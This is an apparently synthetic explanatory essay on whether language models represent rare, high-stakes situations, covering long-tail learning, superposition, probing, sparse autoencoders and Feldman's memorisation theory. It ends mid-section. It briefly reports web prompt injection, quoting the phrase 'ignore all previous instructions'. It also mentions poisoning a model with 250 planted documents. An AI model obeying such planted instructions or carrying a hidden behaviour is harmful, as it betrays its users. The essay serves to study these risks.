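# Training models to represent rare but high-stakes situations

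## Rare situations, high stakes and what it means to represent them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, and their training mostly rewards them for doing well on what is common in that text. Some of the situations that matter most when people use a model are rare, such as a gas leak, a web page with hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI assistant, or a user who has just taken an overdose. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training gives a model a reliable internal representation of these situations, and about what developers should do when it doesn't.

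Suppose ten conversations in every million are emergencies. A model that fails all ten loses 0.001 percentage points of accuracy, a drop that an ordinary test would never detect. Suppose also that a failed emergency does 100,000 times the harm of an ordinary error, and that 5% of the model's ordinary answers are wrong. If each ordinary error does one unit of harm, the roughly 50,000 ordinary errors do 50,000 units and the ten failed emergencies do a million, about 95% of the total.

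These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the harm ratio, which nobody can measure well. At a ratio of 5,000, the emergencies and the ordinary errors do equal harm, and at 1,000, the emergencies account for only a sixth of the total. The term *stakes* refers to how much harm follows if the model handles a situation wrongly, regardless of how often the situation occurs.

### What average loss counts

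A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability it gave the token that really came next determines a penalty, called the loss. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of text, and repeats this over the whole collection.

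Sorting the text into kinds shows what the average contains:

$$L = \sum_k p_k L_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the data that belongs to kind $k$, and $L_k$ is the model's average loss on that kind. The formula accounts for frequency but not stakes. To measure expected harm, it would need another factor $s_k$ for the stakes of each kind, which raw text doesn't provide. Predicting 50 milligrams where the source has 5 therefore adds no more to the loss than an equally unlikely mistake in a cake recipe.

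The corrections that the model receives follow the same pattern. Each piece of training data calls for a set of small weight changes, called the gradient. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, states that the expected gradient from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. It adds that rare facts produce sparse, noisy changes, which later changes from common material frequently overwrite. However, a model that predicts a rare example badly gets a bigger correction from it than from a common example that it already predicts well, so late in training, rare examples can account for more of the correction than their share of the data would suggest.

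Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. These ratings could in principle reflect how high the stakes are if raters marked dangerous answers down hard enough, but raters don't reliably do so. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

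### The long tail

The *long tail* is the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data. Word and fact frequencies roughly follow a power law. In a textbook example with a million kinds of case, the second most common kind occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The top thousand kinds then make up about 52% of the data. The other 999,000 make up the remaining 48%, and each accounts for no more than about 0.007%. An *exposure* is one occurrence of a fact, concept or kind of case during training, and a model may get only a handful of exposures to a kind in the long tail.

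Most of the long tail is harmless. The examples in Badhe and colleagues' survey include low-resource languages, local holidays, the procedural rules of lower courts and old craft techniques, but also rare diseases. They cite a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt contained the relevant signs. Frequency alone doesn't distinguish a rare disease from a local holiday, so someone has to judge the stakes separately.

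### How rare the dangerous situations are

Published rates exist for several kinds of danger, but their units aren't directly comparable. Among physical hazards, road deaths are about the best counted. NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency, estimates that 16,750 people died in crashes on American roads in the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half*). Its estimate for the first quarter alone was 0.99 (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026). At the half-year rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would drive for about 9,800 years per death.

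Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions meant to manipulate visiting AI systems, such as "ignore all previous instructions". They confirmed such text on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. This is only a rough count of attacks, because it includes instructions that some site owners plant to keep AI systems away from their content, and a search based on known phrases misses attacks in new wording. The rate also changes as attackers respond to what works. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers, who scanned the same web archive repeatedly and saw malicious cases rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

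Manipulation of the user is harder to count. The nearest figure comes from Sharma and colleagues' automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Because the first figure measures potential, it can include conversations in which nobody tried to manipulate anyone.

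OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the first-hand source on emergencies that people raise with a chatbot. It estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The shares of users in a given week are larger, at 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warns that because these events are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot.

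Such rates become a practical problem at scale. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that odd model behaviours too unlikely to show up in testing will occur with some regularity after release. The same is true of odd situations. If one conversation in ten million is of a certain kind, a test on 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including it, while a service that handles 100 million conversations a day will encounter it about ten times a day.

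Not all high-stakes situations are this rare. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had another company's model score the answers for safety from 1 to 7. The median was 6 in all four countries, but between 21% and 26% of the conversations scored 3 or lower, which the study counts as high-risk. Each conversation took the score of its worst answer, so long conversations had more chances to fail, and an AI judge may not score answers as a clinician would. Even so, the median alone would not have revealed that more than a fifth of the conversations scored so low. The hard cases for training are rarer than these, which can be found without special methods.

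### The curse of rarity

Engineers working on self-driving cars met this problem early, and Liu and Feng (2022) named it and described it mathematically in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Their argument starts from how training estimates the gradient. At each step, the algorithm computes a weight change for each sample in a batch and averages the changes. Suppose a vast group of normal driving samples produces changes that cancel out on average, while a tiny group of safety-critical events provides all the useful signal about safety. The changes from normal driving cancel only over a great many samples, so in any single batch they leave a remainder that is noise.

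Liu and Feng then compare two ways of estimating the gradient. One averages over everything. The other sets the contribution of the normal samples to zero and keeps only the critical ones. Both are right on average, but their variances differ. Write $\rho$ for the share of critical events, and assume that the typical size of a change does not depend on whether the sample is critical. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all samples}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical samples only})$$

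When critical events are one in a million, an estimate from all the data has at least a million times the variance of one from critical events alone. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so training on all the data would need batches about a million times larger to get an equally clear signal.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption about size. Liu and Feng defend it mainly for the beginning of training, when the weights are random and each sample changes them more or less arbitrarily. Later, a model that already handles normal driving gets only small corrections from it, so the noise shrinks and a factor of a million is probably too pessimistic. The cleaner estimate is difficult too, because someone must decide which events are critical. These should include near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show what a successful escape looks like. They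 should exclude the uneventful stretch before a crash, which holds no information about safety.

Dangerous events on the road are rare, and they also differ from each other in weather, road layout, the number of other vehicles and what each driver does. The amount of data a model needs can grow exponentially with the number of such dimensions. If emergencies differed in ten yes-or-no respects (day or night, a child involved or not, the user calm or frantic), there would be 1,024 combinations, so a training set of a thousand emergencies would contain each combination about once on average. Adding copies of the same few emergencies wouldn't supply the missing combinations.

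It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. Some dangers vary less than traffic does. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the planted instructions they detected, although searching by key phrases favours attacks that share phrases. Language models can also learn from written accounts of danger, which a car learning from its own driving can't do, and people write about dangers far more often than they meet them. Safety leaflets, news reports and medical textbooks describe carbon monoxide poisoning at length, but the text contains few messages from people who are being poisoned and haven't realised it. A situation can therefore be rare in use while its name is fairly common in training, and the rates above, which count events on roads, on web pages and in chats, aren't enough to determine how many useful exposures a model gets.

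### Encoded, general, acted on

When a model processes a message, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations. A *representation* is a pattern in those activations that stands for a concept and can affect the output. Researchers often look for one with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that they train on the activations. To probe for carbon monoxide poisoning, say, a researcher would gather some texts that describe it and some that don't, run them all through the model and record the activations $h$ at one layer. The researcher then fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ comes out high for the poisoning texts and low for the rest. If the score also sorts new texts correctly, the concept is readable from the activations. (Matters get harder where a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call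 superposition and try to untangle with a second network, a sparse autoencoder.)

A successful probe settles less than it may seem to, because people tend to run together three questions about a model and a danger.

- **Is the concept encoded?** The probe tests this, on texts like the ones the researcher collected.
- **Does it cover unfamiliar instances?** A user might write that the whole family has had headaches since the heating came on and that the dog won't get up, without mentioning gas or a boiler. A pattern that responds to the words "carbon monoxide" would pass the probe and miss this message.
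- **Does it guide action?** The activations may mark the danger perfectly well while the answer recommends painkillers and rest.

A *robust* representation fires on unfamiliar instances of the concept, is separable from other concepts, and affects behaviour.

One recent experiment shows how hard it is to separate these questions using only a model's outputs. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, wrote 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency and asked each chatbot how soon the person needed care. In 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%, with a confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%), the chatbot chose a less urgent level, every time "within 24 to 48 hours". The explanations often acknowledged that the person was deteriorating severely, but justified the lower level by the absence of a classic marker, such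 as active suicidal intent or current violence. These errors could be failures to act on a recognised danger, but they look at least as much like the result of a concept of emergency that relies on textbook cases. The written explanations don't show which is right, because they are not a direct reading of the activations.

Here too, it matters whether a model can separate emergencies from other cases. Of the chatbots' wrong answers, 97% overstated the urgency, and a model that called everything an emergency would get every emergency right. The messages also included every fact needed to judge the urgency, which real users' messages seldom do.

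A model that fails in 5.5% of emergencies does much better than the one in the opening example, which failed every time. But with ten emergencies per million and the same harm ratio, those failures still account for about half of the total harm it does. At a failure rate of 52%, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite from a structured test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health assistant, the share is about 91%.

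Four views offer ways to reduce that share, or reasons to think it will fall by itself. On the frequency view, models represent well what they see often, so a rare situation gets a weak or tangled representation until the model sees it more. On the memorisation view, a large enough model can learn a rare case by storing very few examples, and storing them is enough. On the reweighting view, the problem is averaging over cases, and rare, high-stakes cases should count for more in training than their numbers warrant. On the targeted-training view, developers should write, generate or search out the missing cases and train on them directly.

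## The view that models represent what they see often

According to the frequency view, a model uses its limited internal space to represent whatever lowers its average loss, and representing common things lowers it most. If that is right, developers can't compensate for a weak representation of a rare danger by working only on the finished model. They have to change the training data so that the model sees the danger often enough.

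### Competition for space

Text contains far more concepts than a layer of a model has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey what is known about how networks cope. In the standard account, each concept, or *feature*, has a direction $w_i$ in the space of activations. The activations are the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

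$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other. When a model stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and this is superposition. A probe that reads feature $i$ along its own direction then picks up part of the others as well. If every direction has length one, the reading is

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

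The second term is interference. Suppose a danger occurs once per million messages, and its direction has an overlap of 0.5 with that of a harmless concept that occurs a thousand times per million. The probe gives the same output for the harmless concept at strength 2 as for the danger at strength 1. If the harmless concept reaches strength 2 in only 1% of its occurrences, the probe still gives ten false alarms for each real danger.

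Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, turn this overlap into a measure for single features. The *entanglement* of a feature is its largest overlap with any other, ignoring the sign:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |w_i \cdot w_j|$$

Whether a feature gets a clean direction depends on how much it lowers the average loss. Suppose that recognising a medical emergency lowers the loss by 3 units on one token in a million, and that recognising the layout of a recipe lowers it by 0.1 on one token in 10,000. The emergency feature then lowers the average loss by 0.000003, and the recipe feature lowers it by 0.00001, more than three times as much. Whether lives depend on recognising the emergency doesn't affect this comparison.

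Some evidence from real models links the loss to the timing of concept learning. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 lexical, syntactic and semantic concepts through 19 training checkpoints of two small open models. They measured how sensitive the loss was to the directions that represented each concept. This sensitivity generally first peaked at or before the point when a probe's accuracy was rising fastest, as one would expect if the loss drives the learning. Timing alone doesn't show whether models represent rare concepts less well.

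Rarity also has an advantage, because two rare features can share a single dimension with little interference. If one points up and the other down, a decoder that cuts off negative values can recover both, and it fails only when both are present at once, which almost never happens if they are rare. In Shi and colleagues' worked example, such a decoder recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A model could therefore store a rare danger in a form that its later layers can decode but a linear probe can't. The model still has to learn the feature, so this doesn't refute the frequency view, but it does make a failed probe weaker evidence for that view than it seems.

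### Where a rare skill falls

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory of the order in which models learn things. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, each a fact or a skill that the model either has or lacks. If we sort these by how often they help with a prediction, the $k$-th skill helps on a randomly chosen sample with probability

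$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where the constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose also that every skill saves the same amount of loss each time it helps. The best order to learn them in is then the order of use, and after the first $n$ skills the loss that remains above its floor is

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

Michaud and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at about 0.083 from how loss falls with model size in Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. They also assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, but they don't specify that number. The table shows the formulas' results for three skills, assuming a minimum of 1,000 examples.

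| How often the skill helps | Place in the order | Learnable loss still left at that point | Samples needed for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample in 1,000 | about 57th | 68% | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | about 33,000th | 40% | 1 billion |
| 1 in a billion | about 20 millionth | 24% | 1 trillion |

The values in the third column are so high because $\alpha$ is so small. Halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. A model can learn tens of thousands of skills, and keep improving steadily, without learning the one that matters in an emergency. When it does learn a once-in-a-million skill, its average loss falls by a millionth of the learnable total, which is too small to notice on the training curve.

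The theory does hold in an artificial setting that Michaud and colleagues built to fit it. They gave small networks 500 puzzles at once, some much more common than others. To solve each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string add up to an even or an odd number. The networks solved the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. Each puzzle had its own rough data threshold, below which the networks failed and above which they succeeded, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

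It is less clear that language works this way. Michaud and colleagues looked directly for the skills of the smallest Pythia model by grouping predictions that called for similar weight changes. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08, though they put the uncertainty in their estimate at 0.2 or more. With an exponent of 1.24, the once-in-a-million skill would still come about 20,000th, but only 8% of the learnable loss would remain at that point, so the third column of the table is much less reliable than the second.

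The assumption that skills are independent matters more. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on several skills, and they concede that skills may depend on each other in a hierarchy. Someone who writes that the whole family has had headaches since the heating came on describes a rare situation, a possible carbon monoxide leak, but headaches, heating and families are all common topics. If recognising the danger mostly means combining common skills, we can't infer from the situation's rarity how late a model will learn to recognise it.

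### Facts, from correlation to cause

Some of the early evidence from large models came from two 2023 studies, by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues. They found that the popularity of a person, place or thing strongly predicts whether a model answers questions about it correctly (recounted in Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*). Before training starts, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) forecasts how a model's preference for the right answer will develop, using counts of single words, pairs and triples in the training text. In three small Pythia models, the forecasts explained about 78% of the variation. They did less well at predicting when a model learns each fact, missing by 0.77 to 0.96 doublings of training time. For two of the three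 models, guessing the same time for every fact missed by about one doubling.

These results concern models' answers rather than their representations, which the frequency view is about. Merullo, Smith and colleagues tested that view in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), using 25 kinds of factual relation, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object, then tested whether the mapping from subject to object inside the model was linear.

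Suppose the model reads "Miles Davis plays the" and predicts "trumpet". Somewhere in its middle layers it has activations $s$ for Miles Davis, and many nonlinear steps later it has activations $o$ that produce the word "trumpet". Merullo and colleagues took eight examples of a relation and worked out, for each, how slight changes in $s$ would change $o$. Averaging over the eight gives a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$ with

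$$o \approx W s + b$$

The same $W$ and $b$ must work for every musician and instrument. To check the formula, the researchers used it to edit the activations for Miles Davis so that the model should predict "guitar" instead. A relation's *causality* score is the share of such edits that work, and a relation that scores above 0.9 counts as nearly perfectly linear.

Causality rose with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was only 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object alone, so co-occurrence seems to matter more than either. The average causality score passed 0.9 at about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B, which are open models with about 7, 6 and 1 billion parameters. Merullo and colleagues checked this in the two OLMo models at eight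 stages of training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. Even at the earliest stage, a relation that had passed the threshold was very likely to be linear, so the number of co-occurrences mattered more than the model's general capability.

Frequency can also be estimated from linearity. A regression on one model's linearity scores estimated how often an object appeared in the training text, and for relations it wasn't fitted on, the estimate was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Its estimates of how often the subject and object appeared together were hardly better than guessing the average, which fits poorly with the claim that co-occurrence causes linearity.

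Linear form appears "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the thresholds. The thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so we can't infer from them what happens to one rare pair in a relation whose other pairs are common. A model can also recall facts that it doesn't hold in linear form. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, although star and constellation had co-occurred only about 21 times on average and the causality score was just 44%. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model does this. For a rare danger, the worry would then be more that developers can't find the model's knowledge or use it to steer the model with simple tools than that the model lacks it.

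Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because that would have meant training models again on altered data. Chan and colleagues did this with small models of 163 million parameters, which they trained from scratch to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. The models first picked whichever country they had seen mentioned more often. Later they tended to pick the one in a particular position in the question, and only then the one that really is larger. Chan and colleagues then selected the training text again so that all countries got roughly equal numbers of mentions. The first habit nearly disappeared, and the correct method emerged earlier and more strongly. With natural frequencies, the models kept some of the bias to the end, and did better when the right answer was also the more frequent name. (The models also needed a minimum share of practice sentences, somewhere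 between 0.01% and 0.1% of the data.)

This is the best causal evidence for the frequency view, but it comes from one kind of task and concerns the models' answers rather than their activations. The new selection also changed the topics of the text, with less on American politics, for example, and more on fruit in Madagascar. Larger models can also make up for some of the imbalance. Among the OLMo-2 models, which were trained on natural text, those with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare the areas of countries, while the 13-billion model learned it after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. None of the countries was rare compared with emergencies, since even Luxembourg appears 6.8 million times in the OLMo-2 training text.

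### Adding the unwanted data

Li and colleagues studied toxic language, which is closer to danger than countries and capitals are. Developers usually filter toxic text out of training data. If the frequency view is right, a model that has seen little of it should have a representation of toxicity that is entangled with other concepts, so filtering should make toxicity harder to remove.

They first trained a toy transformer with only four dimensions on sequences from three random processes. The sequences had 12 features, and among any 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. In practice, the features with plenty of training data had an entanglement of about 0.8. When one process contributed little data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the level of the others.

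Li and colleagues then trained versions of OLMo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text (a dataset called C4) plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ran from 0 to 25% in steps of five points. They fitted a linear probe for toxicity to every attention head, a unit within a layer that moves information between words. The average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate with 25% 4chan text than with none (the 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 1.18). The distribution of accuracies also had a fatter upper tail, which means that more heads were good at detecting toxicity.

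Li and colleagues then used *steering*, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it generates text. They shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. If the toxicity direction overlaps with other concepts, the shift disturbs those too, so a direction with less overlap allows a larger shift for the same damage. The table compares the toxicity of the models' output, from 0 to 100, on prompts from a dataset about demographic groups.

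| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the four treatments it was less toxic. Weak steering barely harmed its general language ability, with a loss on ordinary text of 2.65, compared with 2.63 for the clean model under the same treatment. Strong steering produced the most dramatic result in the table but did more harm to language ability, with a loss of 3.23 compared with 2.88.

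Above 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean one. Li and colleagues don't explain the turning point and advise developers to find it by experiment. Perhaps the representation of toxicity had by then improved about as much as it could, while more 4chan text kept making the unsteered models more toxic.

Of the results here, this one comes closest to what the frequency view recommends, because the experimenters changed the data, probes improved, and the model became easier to control. However, Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly only in the toy model, and inferred it for OLMo-1B from the probes and the steering. The amounts of added data were also large. The smallest addition, 5%, is 5,000 times the share of a danger that makes up ten parts per million of the text. The experiment shows that adding a lot of data can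 sharpen a model's representation of a concept, but not how little data would be enough.

### Missing from the tool or from the model

Researchers can also look for concepts without naming them in advance, using a sparse autoencoder. It represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, then reconstructs the activations from those few. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. If the training works well, each feature represents something recognisable.

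In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features, and found that nearly all the common ones did but most of the rare ones didn't. The frequency at which an autoencoder became more likely than not to include a concept was consistently slightly below one divided by its number of live features, meaning those that ever fire. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an autoencoder would need about a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

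This formula is weaker evidence for the frequency view than it first appears, because at least part of the boundary it describes comes from the autoencoder. The boundary moved when Templeton and colleagues changed the autoencoder's size and left Claude unchanged. Claude could list all the London boroughs, and dozens of streets in many areas, yet the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues also point out that they trained the autoencoders on text very similar to Claude's training text. Concepts that were rare in one were therefore rare in the other, and nobody can tell from these results which mattered. A model may also have information about a concept that lacks its own feature. For example, it could identify New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State.

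Autoencoders also have a frequency bias. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) analyzes a single isolated feature and shows that the update to its direction is proportional to how often the feature is active, so the same error produces a correction a thousand times smaller for a feature that is a thousand times rarer. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives a small example from vision, in which an autoencoder for bird photographs failed to find birds with purple underparts. The paper attributes this failure to the autoencoder's data, which contained only a handful of such birds.

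If the autoencoder is missing rare concepts that the model represents, retraining only the autoencoder should reveal them. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this for the open model Gemma-2b in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They expanded a sample of about 9,200 tokens of physics text to 13.9 million tokens by searching a general web collection for similar passages. An existing autoencoder trained further on this text had features for many more of the rare physics terms than one trained further on general text. A training loss that gives more weight to the worst-handled examples improved coverage further. Gemma itself hadn't changed, so it already represented whatever the specialised autoencoder found.

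Specialised autoencoders can also help to correct a model. In a separate experiment on a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier mostly learned to detect gender, and its accuracy was 24.4% in the group where it did worst. Deleting the gender-related features found by general autoencoders raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0%, while deleting those found by autoencoders specialised on text similar to the biographies raised it to 88.5%. This advantage nearly vanished (89.5% against 89.0%) when they also retrained the classifier after the deletion. Still, a general-purpose autoencoder can miss concepts that its model contains, so a list of the features it finds is poor evidence that the model lacks a rare concept.

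### What to count

All these results depend on being able to count exposures. Counting works fairly well for facts, because a text that mentions both France and Paris has a good chance of being about the connection between them. It works less well for looser concepts. When Merullo and colleagues added eight commonsense relations, such as which kind of person does which task, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality fell from 0.82 to 0.42. They suspect the counts are at fault, because a model can learn what historians do from text that never contains the phrase "researching history".

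A more general test found no relationship between frequency and learning. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collected 1,270 criteria for judging text, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. For each criterion, they estimated how capable a language model has to be to grasp it, and looked up how often the words in its name occur in a large web collection. If frequency governs learning, less capable models should grasp the criteria with common names, and the correlation should be clearly negative. It was +0.03, with an interval from -0.02 to +0.09. A smaller test, on 37 concepts that the more capable models could apply from the name alone, also failed to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

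This is evidence against the idea that a concept's name has to be common, but much weaker evidence against the frequency view itself. "Active voice" consists of two common words, and most occurrences of "active" and "voice" have nothing to do with grammar. For this reason, Spangher and colleagues call name frequency a coarse proxy. They also compared models of different capability instead of following one model through its training, and they had to use one public dataset in place of the models' own training data. Name counts would also be misleading for dangers, as the carbon monoxide example showed.

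Grammar allows a cleaner test, because the experimenter can make the words rare without changing the rule. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones for 67 kinds of contrast, first using common words and then very rare ones that occur roughly 16 to 160 times per billion words. It tests whether seven base models give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Rare words made every sentence much less probable, but accuracy, which was 76% to 79% with common words, fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. The models still favored a plural noun after "these", even when the noun was obscure. The losses were concentrated in contrasts that depend on the particular word, such as whether the rare verb "loll" can take an object.

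If dangers behave like words in this respect, the frequency view applies best to those that depend on one specific fact, such as the lethal dose of an obscure drug or a poisonous plant that looks like an edible one. A model can't derive such a fact from a general rule, and it may well not have learned the fact after seeing it twice in training. By contrast, if a family has headaches and a newly lit boiler, a model might largely work out the danger by combining common knowledge.

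## The view that memorising a few examples is enough

The memorisation view gives more reason for hope about facts that a model has seen only once or twice, such as the lethal dose of an obscure drug. A model has *memorised* a training example if it gets the example right but would have got it wrong without training on it. The strongest argument for the view is that accurate models already memorise such cases routinely, because a model can't be accurate on long-tailed data without doing so.

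*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) formalised this argument. The best image classifiers fit nearly every training example, although classical theory recommended against this because some examples are atypical or mislabelled. Feldman explains that useful rare examples look just like useless ones, so a good learner has to memorise both.

### What one example is worth

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, which are groups of similar cases that share a correct label. Among photographs of birds, one subpopulation might be a certain species photographed from below against the sky. The learning algorithm starts with the information that a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but not which are which. It also can't reliably predict the label of a subpopulation until it has trained on a member.

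Suppose now that exactly one of the learner's $n$ training examples comes from some subpopulation. A subpopulation with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once with probability

$$n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$$

which is highest when $\alpha = 1/n$. A much more common subpopulation would probably have appeared several times, and any particular one that is much rarer would probably not have appeared at all. But there may be a great many of the much rarer ones, and together they supply some of the single examples too. The learner therefore can't tell whether it has a sample of something that will make up about $1/n$ of future cases or a freak that will never recur. Ignoring the example risks about $1/n$ of its accuracy, while memorising a freak costs almost nothing if there is room to store it. The best policy is to memorise both.

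Feldman's theorem puts a price on doing otherwise. For any learning algorithm $A$,

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \;\geq\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{once-seen examples that } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

In words, the expected error on new cases is at least the lowest error that any learner could achieve, plus a fixed charge for every once-seen training example that the algorithm fails to fit. The charge $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. (The full theorem adds similar charges for subpopulations seen twice, three times and so on.)

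Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples. Half of all cases come from 500 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a thousand each, and the other half from 500,000 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a million each. About 184 of the more common subpopulations will appear exactly once, as will about 500 of the rarer ones, so roughly 73% of these 684 examples are useless. The 684 subpopulations still have an average frequency of about 0.00027, so a learner that gets them all wrong has an error rate 18 percentage points above the best possible. Nearly all of that increase comes from the 184 useful examples, which the learner could not distinguish from the rest.

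Feldman also considers a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow a power law. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner gets wrong adds $0.47/n$ to its expected error, where $n$ is the number of examples. With ten possible labels, a learner that guesses on these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is 15%.

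The same logic applies to mislabelled examples. When an example appears only once, a learner does best to memorise its label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. This is worrying when the stakes are high, because if the only text about a rare antidote gives the wrong dose, a good learner will learn the wrong dose. Similarly, 250 planted documents can be enough to teach a language model a hidden behaviour. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that researchers who study memorisation group valid but unusual examples with plain errors, which affect fairness, robustness and privacy differently. On Feldman's assumptions, a learner can't tell the two apart from one example, though a developer can catch the wrong dose by checking a pharmacology reference.

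### Measuring what a model has memorised

To test the theory, one needs a number for how far a model has memorised an example. Feldman's *memorisation score* is the probability of a correct label with the example in the training data, minus the probability without it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

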